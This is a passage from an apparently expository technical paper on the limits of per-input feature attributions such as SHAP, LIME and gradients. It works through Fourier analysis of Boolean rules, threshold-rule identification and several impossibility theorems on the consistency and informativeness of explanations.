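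Averaging the flip test over all combinations of input values gives an input's influence, which *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) describes as the probability that flipping the input changes the output. For a rule with outputs +1 and −1, the influence is the sum of $\hat f(S)^2$ over all sets $S$ that contain the input. Each input of a three-input parity has influence 1 and surrogate weight 0, while for each input of a three-input majority both values are 1/2.

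The Fourier form also makes SHAP values faster to calculate. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, approximate a model once with a small number of Fourier terms, then compute the values for each new example with a simple sum. Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2024), in *SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, do this for models that take DNA sequences as input. For one of these models, the average time per sequence was 6.5 seconds, compared with 109 seconds for a standard SHAP estimator.

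### Masking with fixed replacements

Analysts of language models usually replace a masked word with a fixed symbol instead of averaging over alternatives. The formula above then no longer applies, but the value function itself still has a Fourier expansion, with the mask in place of the input. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use such an expansion to search for interactions among the words of a text. It has the form

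$$v(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}F(S)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|},$$

so a kept input counts as −1 and a masked one as +1.

To find the Shapley value, follow the term for one set $S$ while inputs arrive in random order. Its parity starts at +1 and changes sign whenever a member of $S$ arrives. The first member to arrive changes it by −2, the next by +2, the one after that by −2, and so on. A given member is equally likely to take any of the $|S|$ positions. If $|S|$ is even, the changes of −2 and +2 are equally common and average to zero. If $|S|$ is odd, there is one extra −2, so the average is $-2/|S|$. Adding up the terms gives

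$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{\substack{S\ni i\\ |S|\ \text{odd}}}\frac{F(S)}{|S|}.$$

Kang and colleagues leave out the factor −2 in a summary table of attribution scores, but include it in the derivation in their appendix. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) also includes it. The factor is correct, as we can check with a one-input model whose output is 0 when the input is masked and 1 when it is kept. The Shapley value must then be 1. The coefficients are $F(\varnothing)=1/2$ and $F(\{1\})=-1/2$, so the formula gives 1 with the factor and −1/2 without it. Coding kept inputs as +1 would change the factor to +2.

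With fixed replacements, then, interactions of even order have no effect on any Shapley value. Fumagalli and colleagues express this by splitting a value function into an odd and an even part,

$$v_{\text{odd}}(T)=\frac{v(T)-v(N\setminus T)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(T)=\frac{v(T)+v(N\setminus T)}{2},$$

and prove that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. This explains the behaviour of the hallway light, whose switches had scores of 1/5 when there were five of them and 0 when there were four. It also explains the zeros for XOR at (1, 1) with everything off as the reference. The outputs with neither input, the first, the second and both are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Every set has the same output as its complement, so the value function is purely even, and the scores are the same as for a model that always returns 0.

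Terms of even order do contribute to the score under a uniform reference, because averaging changes how the output depends on the mask. A parity of two inputs contributes to $v$ only when the analyst keeps both, so its contribution is an AND function of the mask, which has both odd and even parts.

Fumagalli and colleagues use their result to explain a common technique in SHAP software, which runs the model on each random mask and its complement. They prove that this pairing separates the regressions for the odd and even parts. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only odd-order terms. With 10,000 masks and roughly 1,000 interactions in the regression, its error was at least six times lower than that of a similar estimator without interactions, and 62 times lower on one data set. OddSHAP still estimates the same $n$ numbers, and its accuracy comes partly from ignoring the even part of the model's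 behaviour.

In the same experiments, Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that treats all interactions of order five and above as zero. It did well on most of the tree-based models but much worse on two neural networks, one for sentiment and one for images. They attribute the difference to high-order interactions, which they estimated to be largely negligible in the tree-based models but still present in the networks.

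### How many numbers disappear

A value function $v$ on $n$ inputs consists of $2^n$ numbers, while an attribution has only $n$ scores. With 20 inputs, 1,048,576 numbers become 20. Because Shapley values are linear in $v$, an analyst could change the masked outputs of any value function in $2^n-n$ independent directions without altering any score. With three inputs, that is five directions out of eight. Reporting $v(\varnothing)$ as well, as many programs do, removes only one of these directions.

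With fixed replacements, the even-order Fourier coefficients, which are half of the $2^n$ total, have no effect on the scores. Each input's score combines all the odd-order coefficients whose sets contain that input. With 20 inputs, each score combines 262,144 coefficients.

This count covers every value function. It does not show how much of a particular model's behaviour the missing numbers account for, or whether $n$ numbers are enough for a narrower class of rules. Parseval's identity helps with the first question, and a theorem about threshold rules helps with the second.

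### How well a weighted sum can fit

Let $g(x)=w_0+\sum_i w_ix_i$ be a linear surrogate. By Parseval's identity, its mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(f-g)^2]=(\hat f(\varnothing)-w_0)^2+\sum_i(\hat f(\{i\})-w_i)^2+\sum_{|S|\ge2}\hat f(S)^2.$$

The best surrogate makes the first two parts zero by copying the coefficients of order zero and order one. No choice of weights affects the last part, so

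$$R^2=\frac{W_1}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The R squared of the best linear surrogate is thus the share of the variance at order one. Kang and colleagues use the same argument to show that, for surrogates with larger groups of inputs, the best fit up to any order is the Fourier expansion cut off at that order. In *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) define the readable part of the model as the terms that an explanation may use, and call an explanation truthful if it reproduces that part exactly. They stress that the unreadable remainder is part of the model and not just a fitting error.

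For the rules from the introduction, the variance divides as follows. The last column gives the order-one share for the same kind of rule on ten inputs, where majority means that six or more inputs are on.

| Rule | Order 1 ($R^2$ of best linear fit) | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 1 with ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| All on (AND) | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
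| Exactly one on | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Remainder after dividing by 3 | 1/13 ≈ 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.00001 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The "exactly one on" row illustrates the calculation. The rule outputs 1 (yes) on three of the eight input combinations and 0 (no) on the rest, so its variance is $3/8\times5/8=15/64$. Among those three combinations, $x_1$ is +1 once and −1 twice, so its coefficient is −1/8. The three inputs together have an order-one weight of 3/64, which is a fifth of the variance.

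For AND, the order-one share is $n/(2^n-1)$, because all $2^n$ coefficients are equal. It falls quickly as inputs are added and is under one per cent for ten inputs. Some rules that test for an exact count have an order-one share of zero, as parity does. For example, if a rule on ten inputs is true when exactly five are on, reversing every input leaves the output unchanged, so all odd-order coefficients are zero and the best linear surrogate is a constant.

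Majority holds up much better, but not completely. For an odd number of inputs, multiplying the output by $\sum_i x_i$ gives $|\sum_i x_i|$, so each order-one coefficient is the average of $|\sum_i x_i|$ divided by $n$. For large $n$, that average is close to $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. Squaring the coefficients and adding them up gives

$$W_1\to n\cdot\frac{2}{\pi n}=\frac2\pi\approx0.64.$$

Even in a large vote where everyone counts equally, any weighted sum of the votes leaves more than a third of the variance in the result unexplained.

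Trained models vary widely in how well low-order expansions reproduce their predictions. Ferrere and colleagues fitted such expansions to models on six data sets and measured the fit on the data. An order-one expansion had an R squared of 1.00 for a classifier of edible and poisonous mushrooms and 0.90 for a classifier of chess endgames. For models of the protein GB1, the R squared was only 0.66 even with all pairs included. On fluorescent protein data, an order-one expansion reached 0.97 for a tree-based model and 0.72 for a neural network. The tree-based model predicted less accurately, and Ferrere and colleagues suspect that it had learned only the simpler effects.

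Kang and colleagues measured how well linear fits predict language models' outputs on randomly masked texts. On a sentiment classifier, LIME's R squared fell from 0.83 for reviews of 8 to 15 words to 0.59 for reviews of more than 1,000. On questions whose answers required combining several sentences, LIME's R squared was between 0.38 and 0.53. SHAP's R squared on the sentiment classifier was 0.62 for the shortest reviews and negative for all those longer than 31 words, so predicting the average every time would have been more accurate for those longer reviews.

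The fit is poor because SHAP values must match the output exactly when all inputs are kept and when all are masked. For the three-input parity at (1, 1, 1) with a uniform reference, adding up the SHAP values predicts the eight masked outputs with an R squared of −0.90. The best weighted sum for the same outputs has an R squared of 3/7, which is higher than parity's 0 in the table because $v$, as a function of the mask, is an AND.

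### Which counting rules the coefficients identify

A linear surrogate can fit a rule poorly and still identify it. The best surrogate for AND on ten inputs explains one per cent of the variance, but no other yes/no rule has the same surrogate. This follows from a theorem C. K. Chow proved in 1961. Suppose $f$ is a threshold rule, meaning that it compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, and $g$ is any yes/no rule with the same average output and the same order-one coefficients. Then $f$ and $g$ agree on every input.

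To prove this, let $f$ be the sign of $\ell(x)=w_0+\sum_iw_ix_i$, with weights such that $\ell$ is never zero. The averages of $f\ell$ and $g\ell$ are equal because they depend only on the $n+1$ coefficients that the two rules share. But $f\ell$ equals $|\ell|$ everywhere, while $g\ell$ equals $-|\ell|$ wherever $g$ differs from $f$. Any difference would make the average of $g\ell$ smaller than that of $f\ell$, so $g$ must equal $f$ everywhere.

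Kang and colleagues show that an input's Banzhaf value is $-2F(\{i\})$, an order-one coefficient of the value function. By Chow's theorem, if the masked output is always yes or no and follows a threshold rule, the Banzhaf values and the average masked output together determine all $2^n$ masked outputs. *The Inverse Shapley Value Problem* (2012) similarly rewrites the Shapley values of a yes/no rule in terms of correlations with single inputs, under a distribution that gives more weight to combinations with nearly all or nearly none of the inputs on. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (2020) compares threshold rules by $n+1$ coefficients of this kind.

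But the theorem requires exact coefficients. For AND on ten inputs, with outputs scored as 1 and 0, each order-one coefficient is 1/1024, so rounding to two decimals would give ten zeros.

Parity, exact counts and remainders are not threshold rules, and their coefficients do not identify them:

- **Parity:** "An odd number is on" and "an even number is on" have the same average output, and all their order-one coefficients are zero, yet they disagree on every input.
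- **Exact count:** For three inputs, "exactly one is on" shares its average and its order-one coefficients with a rule that answers yes in three quite different cases: nothing is on, only the first input is on, or only the second and third are.
- **Remainder:** "The number on is a multiple of three" answers yes for three inputs when all are off or all are on. A rule that answers yes only for (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1) has the same coefficients.

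Knowing in advance that a rule depends only on the count helps less than one might expect. Call such a rule symmetric. Two inputs that are both on are then interchangeable, as are two that are both off, so any method and reference that treat all inputs alike will produce at most two different scores for one example. If $k$ inputs are on, with score $a$, and the rest are off, with score $b$, completeness under a uniform reference also requires

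$$ka+(n-k)b=f(x)-\hat f(\varnothing).$$

When every input is on, only $a$ remains, and it equals the output minus the average output, divided by $n$. SHAP therefore gives the same scores there to any two counting rules that have the same output at that input and the same overall share of yes answers. Yet there are 2,048 yes/no counting rules on ten inputs, because each of the eleven possible counts can have either answer.

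### The order of parity

Majority and AND need only a weighted sum of the inputs and a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert generalized this to rules that add up functions of small groups of inputs and compare the total with a threshold. They called the size of the largest group that a rule needs its order. A rule's order in this sense can differ from the order of its highest-order Fourier term. Majority on three inputs has order one, although it has a Fourier term of order three.

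They proved that parity on $n$ inputs has order $n$. The argument resembles the proof of Chow's theorem. Suppose $p$ is a sum of functions of at most $n-1$ inputs each, and its sign matches the parity $\chi_N$ everywhere. Then $p(x)\chi_N(x)=|p(x)|$, which has a positive average. But that average is also the Fourier coefficient of $p$ on the full set $N$, which is zero because no function in the sum involves all the inputs. So even if an explanation scores every group of up to $n-1$ inputs, thresholding the sum of those scores gives the wrong parity for some settings of the inputs.

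For counting rules in general, the required group size is the number of times the answer changes as the count rises from 0 to $n$. Averaging $p$ over all rearrangements of the inputs gives a polynomial in the count, which must cross zero wherever the answer changes. Conversely, a polynomial with exactly those crossings is enough to represent the rule. On ten inputs, majority and AND need groups of one, "exactly one on" needs pairs, "a multiple of three" needs groups of seven, and parity needs all ten, the most any rule can need. Single-input scores with a threshold therefore cannot represent a rule such as "exactly one on", but adding scores for pairs is enough.

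### The size of the neighbourhood

The R squared values for these rules so far give equal weight to all input combinations. LIME and similar methods concentrate on versions close to the original example, which can change the result completely. Take a parity of $n$ inputs and create altered versions by flipping each input independently with probability $p$. Let $\rho=1-2p$, and for each input let $s_i$ be −1 if it was flipped and +1 if not. The output on an altered version is the original output times the product of all the $s_i$. The covariance of that product with one $s_i$ is $\rho^{n-1}(1-\rho^2)$, and the $s_i$ are independent, so the best linear fit has

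$$R^2=\frac{n\,\rho^{2(n-1)}(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^{2n}}.$$

For a ten-input parity with everything on, this gives:

| Chance of flipping each input | Average number of flips | Surrogate weight of each input | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With a flip probability of 0.01, about 96% of the versions that differ from the original differ in only one input. Each of these single flips has the same effect, which a weighted sum can describe. The effects fail to add up only in versions with two or more flips, and the sample contains very few of those. At 0.1, about a quarter of all versions have at least two flips, and the weighted sum fits poorly.

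A high R squared in a small neighbourhood is therefore not evidence that a model adds up its inputs. R squared can even be higher for the less additive of two rules. When three inputs are all on and each is flipped with probability 0.01, a linear surrogate has an R squared of 0.96 for parity and 0.04 for majority. With a flip probability of 0.5, the values are 0 and 0.75. Majority has a low R squared in the small neighbourhood because its output changes only when two or three inputs flip together, which a weighted sum describes poorly.

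For parity, the small neighbourhood's weights of 0.83 correctly show that the output is sensitive to each input, but they do not reveal the rule. If an analyst chooses a larger neighbourhood to learn about the model's wider behaviour, the weights show neither the sensitivity nor the rule.

### Smoothing

To make explanations more stable, some methods average a model's output over random changes to the input before explaining it. The effect on interactions depends on the kind of change. If each input flips independently with probability $(1-\rho)/2$, every Fourier term of order $k$ is multiplied by $\rho^k$, so higher-order terms shrink more and no new terms appear.

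Random masking behaves differently, as Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, show. They keep each input with probability $\lambda$ and average the model's output over the resulting masks. A parity term for $S$ then turns into a mixture of terms for all the subsets of $S$:

$$\chi_S\;\to\;\sum_{T\subseteq S}\lambda^{|T|}(1-\lambda)^{|S|-|T|}\,\chi_T.$$

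Masking therefore weakens an interaction and also moves part of its weight to lower orders. For example, an XOR of two inputs can be written as +1 if both or neither are present and −1 if exactly one is. A linear surrogate for this function has an R squared of 0. After smoothing with $\lambda=1/2$, the constant, the two single-input terms and the pair term each have a coefficient of 1/4. The smoothed function equals 1 when both inputs are absent and 0 otherwise, and a linear surrogate for it has an R squared of 2/3. An analyst who explained the smoothed model would find two substantial single-input effects that the original model doesn't have.

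Jin and colleagues also write the model as a sum of ANDs instead of parities. In that form, masking multiplies the term for a set $T$ by $\lambda^{|T|}$. With $\lambda=0.75$, a single-input term keeps three quarters of its size, while a ten-input AND keeps about 6%. The same smoothing reduces the output of a ten-input parity, with all inputs present, from 1 to about 0.001.

Jin and colleagues smooth models so that a prediction based on the most important inputs stays the same when someone adds a few others. They found that keeping at least half of the inputs on average often made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy. But the scores then describe the smoothed model, not the original. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off for image classifiers, where smoothing makes gradient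 maps look cleaner but less faithful to the network. Their analysis concerns frequencies across an image's pixels, not the orders of parities, so it does not measure how much interaction the smoothing removes.

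## Impossibility theorems for per-input scores

The Fourier coefficients show what five particular scores lose on particular rules. Several theorems limit how much a better method could reduce that loss, and what can be correctly concluded about a model from scores that fit it badly. Some of these theorems depend on interactions between inputs, while others hold even for a model with a single input, so a remedy for one failure may not help with another.

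### One explanation for every masked version

A hallway light has three switches, all on, and the reference state is all switches off. The light is on (output 1), and each switch has a Shapley value of 1/3. Anyone who reads these scores as weights would predict an output of 2/3 after the third switch is turned off. But the light goes off (output 0), and recomputing the Shapley values gives the two switches still on a score of 0 each. Both sets of scores add up to the correct output, but they are inconsistent with each other.

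Zhang and colleagues give a clinical example of the same problem. An AI system recommends 4 units of insulin for a diabetic patient with three positive test results, and its explanation gives the results weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what it would recommend without the third result. The other two weights add up to 2, but the system might recommend 3 units and give each remaining result a weight of 1.5.

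Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of models, and let $\mathcal G$ be a smaller class of functions simple enough to serve as explanations, such as weighted sums. For each masked version $z$ of an example, an explanation method returns a function $g_z$ from $\mathcal G$. Zhang and colleagues call the method consistent for a model $f$ if $g_z$ is the same function for every $z$, and efficient if $g_z(z)=f(z)$ for every $z$, so that each explanation matches the model's output on the version it explains. They prove that if $\mathcal F$ contains a model outside $\mathcal G$, no method is both consistent and efficient for all of $\mathcal F$.

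To prove this, take a model $f$ outside $\mathcal G$ and suppose the method is consistent, so it always returns one function $g$ in $\mathcal G$. If the method were also efficient, $g$ would equal $f$ on every masked version and would therefore be the same function, which is impossible because $f$ is not in $\mathcal G$.

This argument works for any model outside $\mathcal G$, so the choice of $\mathcal G$ determines which models the theorem covers. If explanations are weighted sums, the theorem applies to exactly those models whose masked outputs contain an interaction. If explanations may also include scores for pairs, it applies only to models with interactions among three or more inputs. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so when explanations are weighted sums, the theorem applies to a model that differs from one by a millionth just as it does to a parity.

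Zhang and colleagues therefore add two quantitative results. The first is that the share of masked versions on which $f$ and $g$ disagree, multiplied by the number of Fourier coefficients in which they differ, is at least 1. For example, AND on ten inputs and an explanation that always answers no disagree on only one of the 1,024 masked versions, so all 1,024 coefficients must differ. A parity and an explanation that always returns 0 differ in a single coefficient, so they must disagree on every masked version. An explanation that gets only four coefficients wrong is wrong on at least a quarter of the masked versions, although the result doesn't bound the size of those errors.

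The second result allows the explanation to change. Divide the masked versions into regions, give each region its own explanation, and let $g^\dagger$ be the best single explanation for all of them. Let $E$ be the total error of the regional explanations and $D$ their total distance from their own average, both measured as root mean squares. Then the triangle inequality gives

$$E+D\ \ge\ \lVert f-g^\dagger\rVert .$$

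For a parity with outputs +1 and −1, the best weighted sum is the constant 0, which has an error of 1. Regional explanations can reduce the error to zero, but only if their total distance from the average rises to at least 1. Shapley values have zero error because they match the output of each version, but they change from one version to the next.

Zhang and colleagues also found the trade-off on ImageNet photographs, which they divided into 16 patches. They used Harmonica, a regression method that fits a single sum of low-order parities to a model's masked outputs, and a variant that fits several such sums to different regions. With nine sums, the variant's error on images with at most one masked patch was 31.8 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients. The comparison favours Harmonica because it can use pairs and triples of patches.

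A larger class of explanations did not always help, however, because an index with more terms can still assign them worse values. Zhang and colleagues also measured the sum of squared differences between each method's explanation and the model's true coefficients up to order three. On the photographs, this sum was 2.02 for SHAP and 0.47 for the Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues, which scores pairs. On film reviews with whole sentences masked, it was 1.39 for SHAP and 7.01 for the Shapley–Taylor index.

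### How large the error has to be

Some neural networks avoid the need for a separate explanation because their output is a sum of contributions by design. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study how accurate such networks can be when each contribution comes from one input. Let $f^*$ be the function that the network should reproduce, $x$ the example, and $\alpha_i$ the contribution of input $i$. For a set $S$ of inputs, let $x_S$ keep those inputs and set all the others to zero. The insertion error is

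$$\mathrm{InsErr}(S)=\Big|\,f^*(x_S)-f^*(0)-\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\Big|.$$

The insertion error compares the true effect of inserting $S$ into an empty input with the effect that the contributions $\alpha_i$ predict. The deletion error makes the same comparison for removing $S$ from the full input. You et al. sum each error over all $2^d$ sets of the $d$ inputs. The minimum of each total over all choices of $\alpha_i$ is a lower bound on that total for SHAP, LIME and any other list of single-input scores.

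They prove one bound on deletion error, for products, and another on insertion error, for sums of two overlapping products. In the second case, the inputs are on/off and fall into three equal blocks, $U$, $V$ and $W$. One product covers the first two blocks and the other covers the last two, so they share the middle block:

$$\prod_{i\in V}x_i\,\Big(\prod_{i\in U}x_i+\prod_{i\in W}x_i\Big).$$

Finding the scores with the smallest total error is a linear program, which means minimising a linear function under linear constraints. Every such problem has a corresponding maximisation problem, called its dual, and any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the minimum. You et al. construct one such solution and state their theorem's bound in terms of it, but the theorem does not give a rate of growth. They estimated the growth by computing the minimum with a solver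 for increasing numbers of inputs and fitting an exponential curve to the results.

For a single product, a direct calculation confirms the exponential growth. Let all $d$ inputs be on. Removing any non-empty set of them lowers the output by 1, so the scores in every non-empty set would have to add up to 1, which is impossible for two or more inputs. The total error is convex in the scores and treats all inputs alike, so some list of equal scores attains the minimum. If every score is $a$, the total deletion error is

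$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\binom dk\,|1-ka|.$$

For even $d$, the choice $a=2/d$ minimises this sum, and the minimum is

$$\binom{d}{d/2}-1 .$$

The total error is 251 for ten inputs and 184,755 for twenty. The number of sets grows even faster, so the average error per set falls from 0.25 to 0.18. The exponential growth of the total therefore comes mostly from the increase in the number of sets.

If every score is zero, the total insertion error on the sum of two products is $2\cdot2^{d/3}$, because errors come only from sets that complete at least one product. With 30 inputs, this total is 2,048, spread over about a billion sets. The average error is about 0.000002, even though the scores miss the entire output of 2 for the example itself. Random sets of inputs hardly ever complete a product of 20 inputs, so an average over all sets barely reflects the one case that the user wants to explain. The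 theorem still proves that no list of scores is exact.

You et al. describe the inputs in these products as correlated, a word that usually means the inputs vary together in the data. But the bounds come from multiplying the inputs, which is an interaction, so they hold even if the inputs are statistically independent.

If contributions can come from groups of inputs, the error can be zero. You and colleagues prove that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups. For insertion, each group holds the inputs of one term and contributes that term's value, so inserting a set of inputs adds exactly the terms that the set completes. A single product needs one group, however many inputs it has. The hallway light needs far more. With 1 for on and 0 for off, its rule is

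$$\sum_{T\neq\varnothing}(-2)^{|T|-1}\prod_{i\in T}x_i ,$$

which has a term for every non-empty set of switches. With two switches, this is the XOR formula $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ and needs three groups. With twenty, it needs 1,048,575, and leaving out any of them would make the explanation wrong for some set of switches. Groups remove the error in principle, but the explanation is only readable if the rule has few terms in the chosen form.

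### Opposite behaviour with the same score

Readers often want scores to answer questions that may not require reproducing every masked output, such as whether the model uses an input at all or whether raising an applicant's income would raise the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues treat such a question as a statistical test between two hypotheses about the model. The null hypothesis might be that a small increase in the input does not raise the output, and the alternative that it does. The test uses only the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null.

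Its specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null, over all models for which the null is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting the null, over all models for which the alternative is true. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability $p$ has a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$, so the two always add up to 1. A test that makes use of the scores should do better. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the attribution method is complete and linear and the class of models is moderately rich, every test satisfies

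$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1 .$$

A linear method scores a sum of models by adding up the scores for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. The result covers questions about how a model behaves near an example, whether it relies on an irrelevant input, and what a person could change to get a different decision.

The proof needs only two models that receive the same score but behave in opposite ways, and one input is enough to construct them. When a model has a single input, completeness leaves no choice about the score, which must be the output minus the reference output. It doesn't depend on the slope at the example. Take a reference of 0, an example of 1, and two models:

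$$A(t)=t,\qquad B(t)=4t-6\max(0,\,t-\tfrac12).$$

Model A rises steadily. Model B rises to 2 at $t=1/2$ and then falls. Both models return 0 at the reference and 1 at the example, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the input a score of 1 in both models. Raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.8. A test based only on this score rejects the null with the same probability $p$ for both models. Its sensitivity is at most $p$ because of A, and its specificity is at most $1-p$ because of B.

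The limitation remains when models have more inputs. If a model is a sum of one-input functions, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each input the score that its own function would receive alone. Adding any number of functions that each take one new input to A and B therefore doesn't change the first input's score.

The construction requires a model that can change direction between the reference and the example, which even a neural network with two hidden units can do. The reference must also lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. If it were very close to the example, the slope of a model with limited curvature would change little between them, and the score divided by the distance would approximate that slope.

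This failure arises because the score compares the example with a distant reference, while the question concerns small changes near the example. Model B has only one input, so interactions are not the cause and scores for pairs of inputs would not fix it. The gradient, which is not complete, gives the correct slopes of 1 for A and −2 for B. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs.

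The sign of a score can mislead even when the function is a straight line. If $f(t)=t$ and the reference averages zero, an input of −0.5 receives a SHAP value of −0.5, although raising the input would raise the output. A reader can correct for this by checking whether the input lies above or below the reference average, but that correction may fail on a curve. Let $f(t)=t^2$ and let the reference be uniform between −1 and 1. The SHAP value is then $t^2-1/3$, which is the same for $t$ and $-t$, while the slope has opposite signs. Inferring the direction of the slope from the sign of the score is therefore correct for only one point in each pair, or half the time. Correcting for the input's position makes the inference wrong for every nonzero input between −0.58 and 0.58.

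### What an explanation rules out

A test addresses one question at a time, whereas Günther and colleagues measure how much an explanation narrows down the model as a whole. Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of functions that a reader considers possible before seeing the output or explanation. Let $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ be the functions in $\mathcal F$ that match the model's output at the example $x_0$, and let $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ be the functions in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ that also match the explanation.

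Counting functions would be a poor measure of what the explanation adds. The gradient of a decision tree, for instance, is zero everywhere except on the boundaries between its leaves. A gradient of zero rules out the trees with a boundary exactly at $x_0$ and says nothing about the rest. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the two classes by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels:

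$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are random points, and each label $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A class with only one function has a complexity of 0, because a fixed function agrees with random labels no better than chance. A class of functions with values between −1 and 1 that can match every possible labelling has a complexity of 1. An explanation is informative if

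$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}).$$

SHAP can give two different rules the same scores. Take yes as +1, no as −1, and a uniform reference. Of the 128 yes/no rules on three inputs that answer yes when all inputs are on, exactly two give each input a score of 1/3 at that point: parity (yes when an odd number of inputs are on) and majority (yes when at least two are on). The scores sum to 1, which is already the rule's output there, so by completeness the average output must be zero and exactly half of the eight input combinations give yes. The three scores are equal only if the rule treats all inputs alike, and only parity and majority meet both conditions.

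This explanation is informative by Günther and colleagues' definition. For a single random point, the complexity falls from 0.875 to 0.75, and the reader can discard 126 of the 128 rules. But the two remaining rules disagree on six of the eight input combinations, including all three that are one flip from the starting point. An explanation can therefore be informative and still not answer an important question, such as what flipping one input would do to the output. Because the definition is easy to satisfy, the negative results are more serious.

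Günther and colleagues prove that common explanations fall below that bar when the class of possible functions is large, and clear it when the class is restricted:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a bounded rate; polynomials of bounded degree and coefficients |
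| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchors | Decision trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactuals | All differentiable functions | Functions with a limit on how fast the output changes |

The proof for gradients takes the function that best fits the random labels and changes it only in a tiny region around $x_0$, so that it has the required gradient there. The region can be small enough to contain none of the random points, so the altered function fits the labels just as well. Knowing the gradient at $x_0$ therefore doesn't limit how well the function can fit the labels. This holds even if the model is known to stay within a small distance of a straight line, because tiny ripples can give it almost any slope at one point. Preventing such alterations requires limiting how quickly the gradient can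 change, as well as its size.

SHAP draws on a much larger part of the input space, so small changes around $x_0$ are not enough. When the masked inputs are drawn independently of the kept ones, the SHAP values depend on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$. If the inputs are continuous, a random point almost never shares a coordinate with $x_0$. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put each random point in its own tiny leaf and fit its label there without changing the outputs that determine the SHAP values.

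That argument does not apply to on/off inputs, where every combination except the opposite of $x_0$ has at least one input value in common with $x_0$. This is why SHAP scores eliminated so many rules in the three-input example. Interactions cause the ambiguity between parity and majority, whereas Günther and colleagues' result depends on a continuous function being free to vary between points.

The same result can be proved for generalised additive models, which are sums of one-input functions and contain no interactions. SHAP is exact on these models in the usual sense, since each score equals the input's own function at $x_0$ minus that function's average. But if each one-input function can be a tree of any depth, its value at $x_0$ gives almost no information about its values elsewhere.

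Limiting a tree's depth to $K$ restores informativeness because the tree then has at most $2^K$ leaves. Completeness reveals the average output. A tree that uses all its leaves to fit the random labels has none left to adjust its average, so some labellings become impossible once the average is known. The proof uses a sample of at least $2^K$ points, which is 64 for a depth of six and over a million for a depth of twenty. The guarantee for deep trees is therefore positive but weak.

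Restricting the data to part of the input space does not necessarily make SHAP more useful. Günther and colleagues give an example in which two inputs are always equal, so the data lie on the diagonal of a square. SHAP also evaluates the model off the diagonal, at combinations that never occur. For functions that are constant on each cell of a grid and average zero, the off-diagonal values can be chosen to produce the required scores without changing any prediction on real data, so the scores contain no information about the model's behaviour on the data.

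Anchors, which state a rule and the proportion of cases in which it holds, fail in a different way. If a rule holds in 95% of cases, a deep tree can place the exceptions at any of the random points. A rule without exceptions would fix the label throughout its region. A counterfactual found by local search fixes the label at only one other point, and this restricts the model's output in the region around that point only if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

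A developer can therefore make explanations more useful by disclosing a property of the model, such as its depth or a limit on how fast it changes. Günther and colleagues also add information to the explanation itself. Their locally stable gradient explanation reports the gradient together with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that this explanation is informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients, while the gradient alone is not informative for that class. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) later propose supplementing standard explanations with cards that give additional information, in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

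### Whether trained models escape

One objection is that these theorems allow models that training would never produce. Nobody trains a tree with a separate leaf around every random point, and the output of a network that fits smooth data may not turn sharply just before the example. The objection is strongest against Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because specificity and sensitivity are minimum values over a whole class of models, so a single pair of models can lower them even if a test gives the right answer for nearly every model in use.

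Günther and colleagues' negative results hold for every function in the class, including the simplest, so they are not worst cases in the same sense. Even if the model is a straight line, its gradient is uninformative to a reader who knows only that the model is differentiable, because that reader cannot rule out more complicated functions with the same gradient. The width of the class reflects how much the reader knows about the model. Training may well produce a narrower class, but the reader cannot rely on its limits until someone establishes them, and the scores do not provide that evidence.

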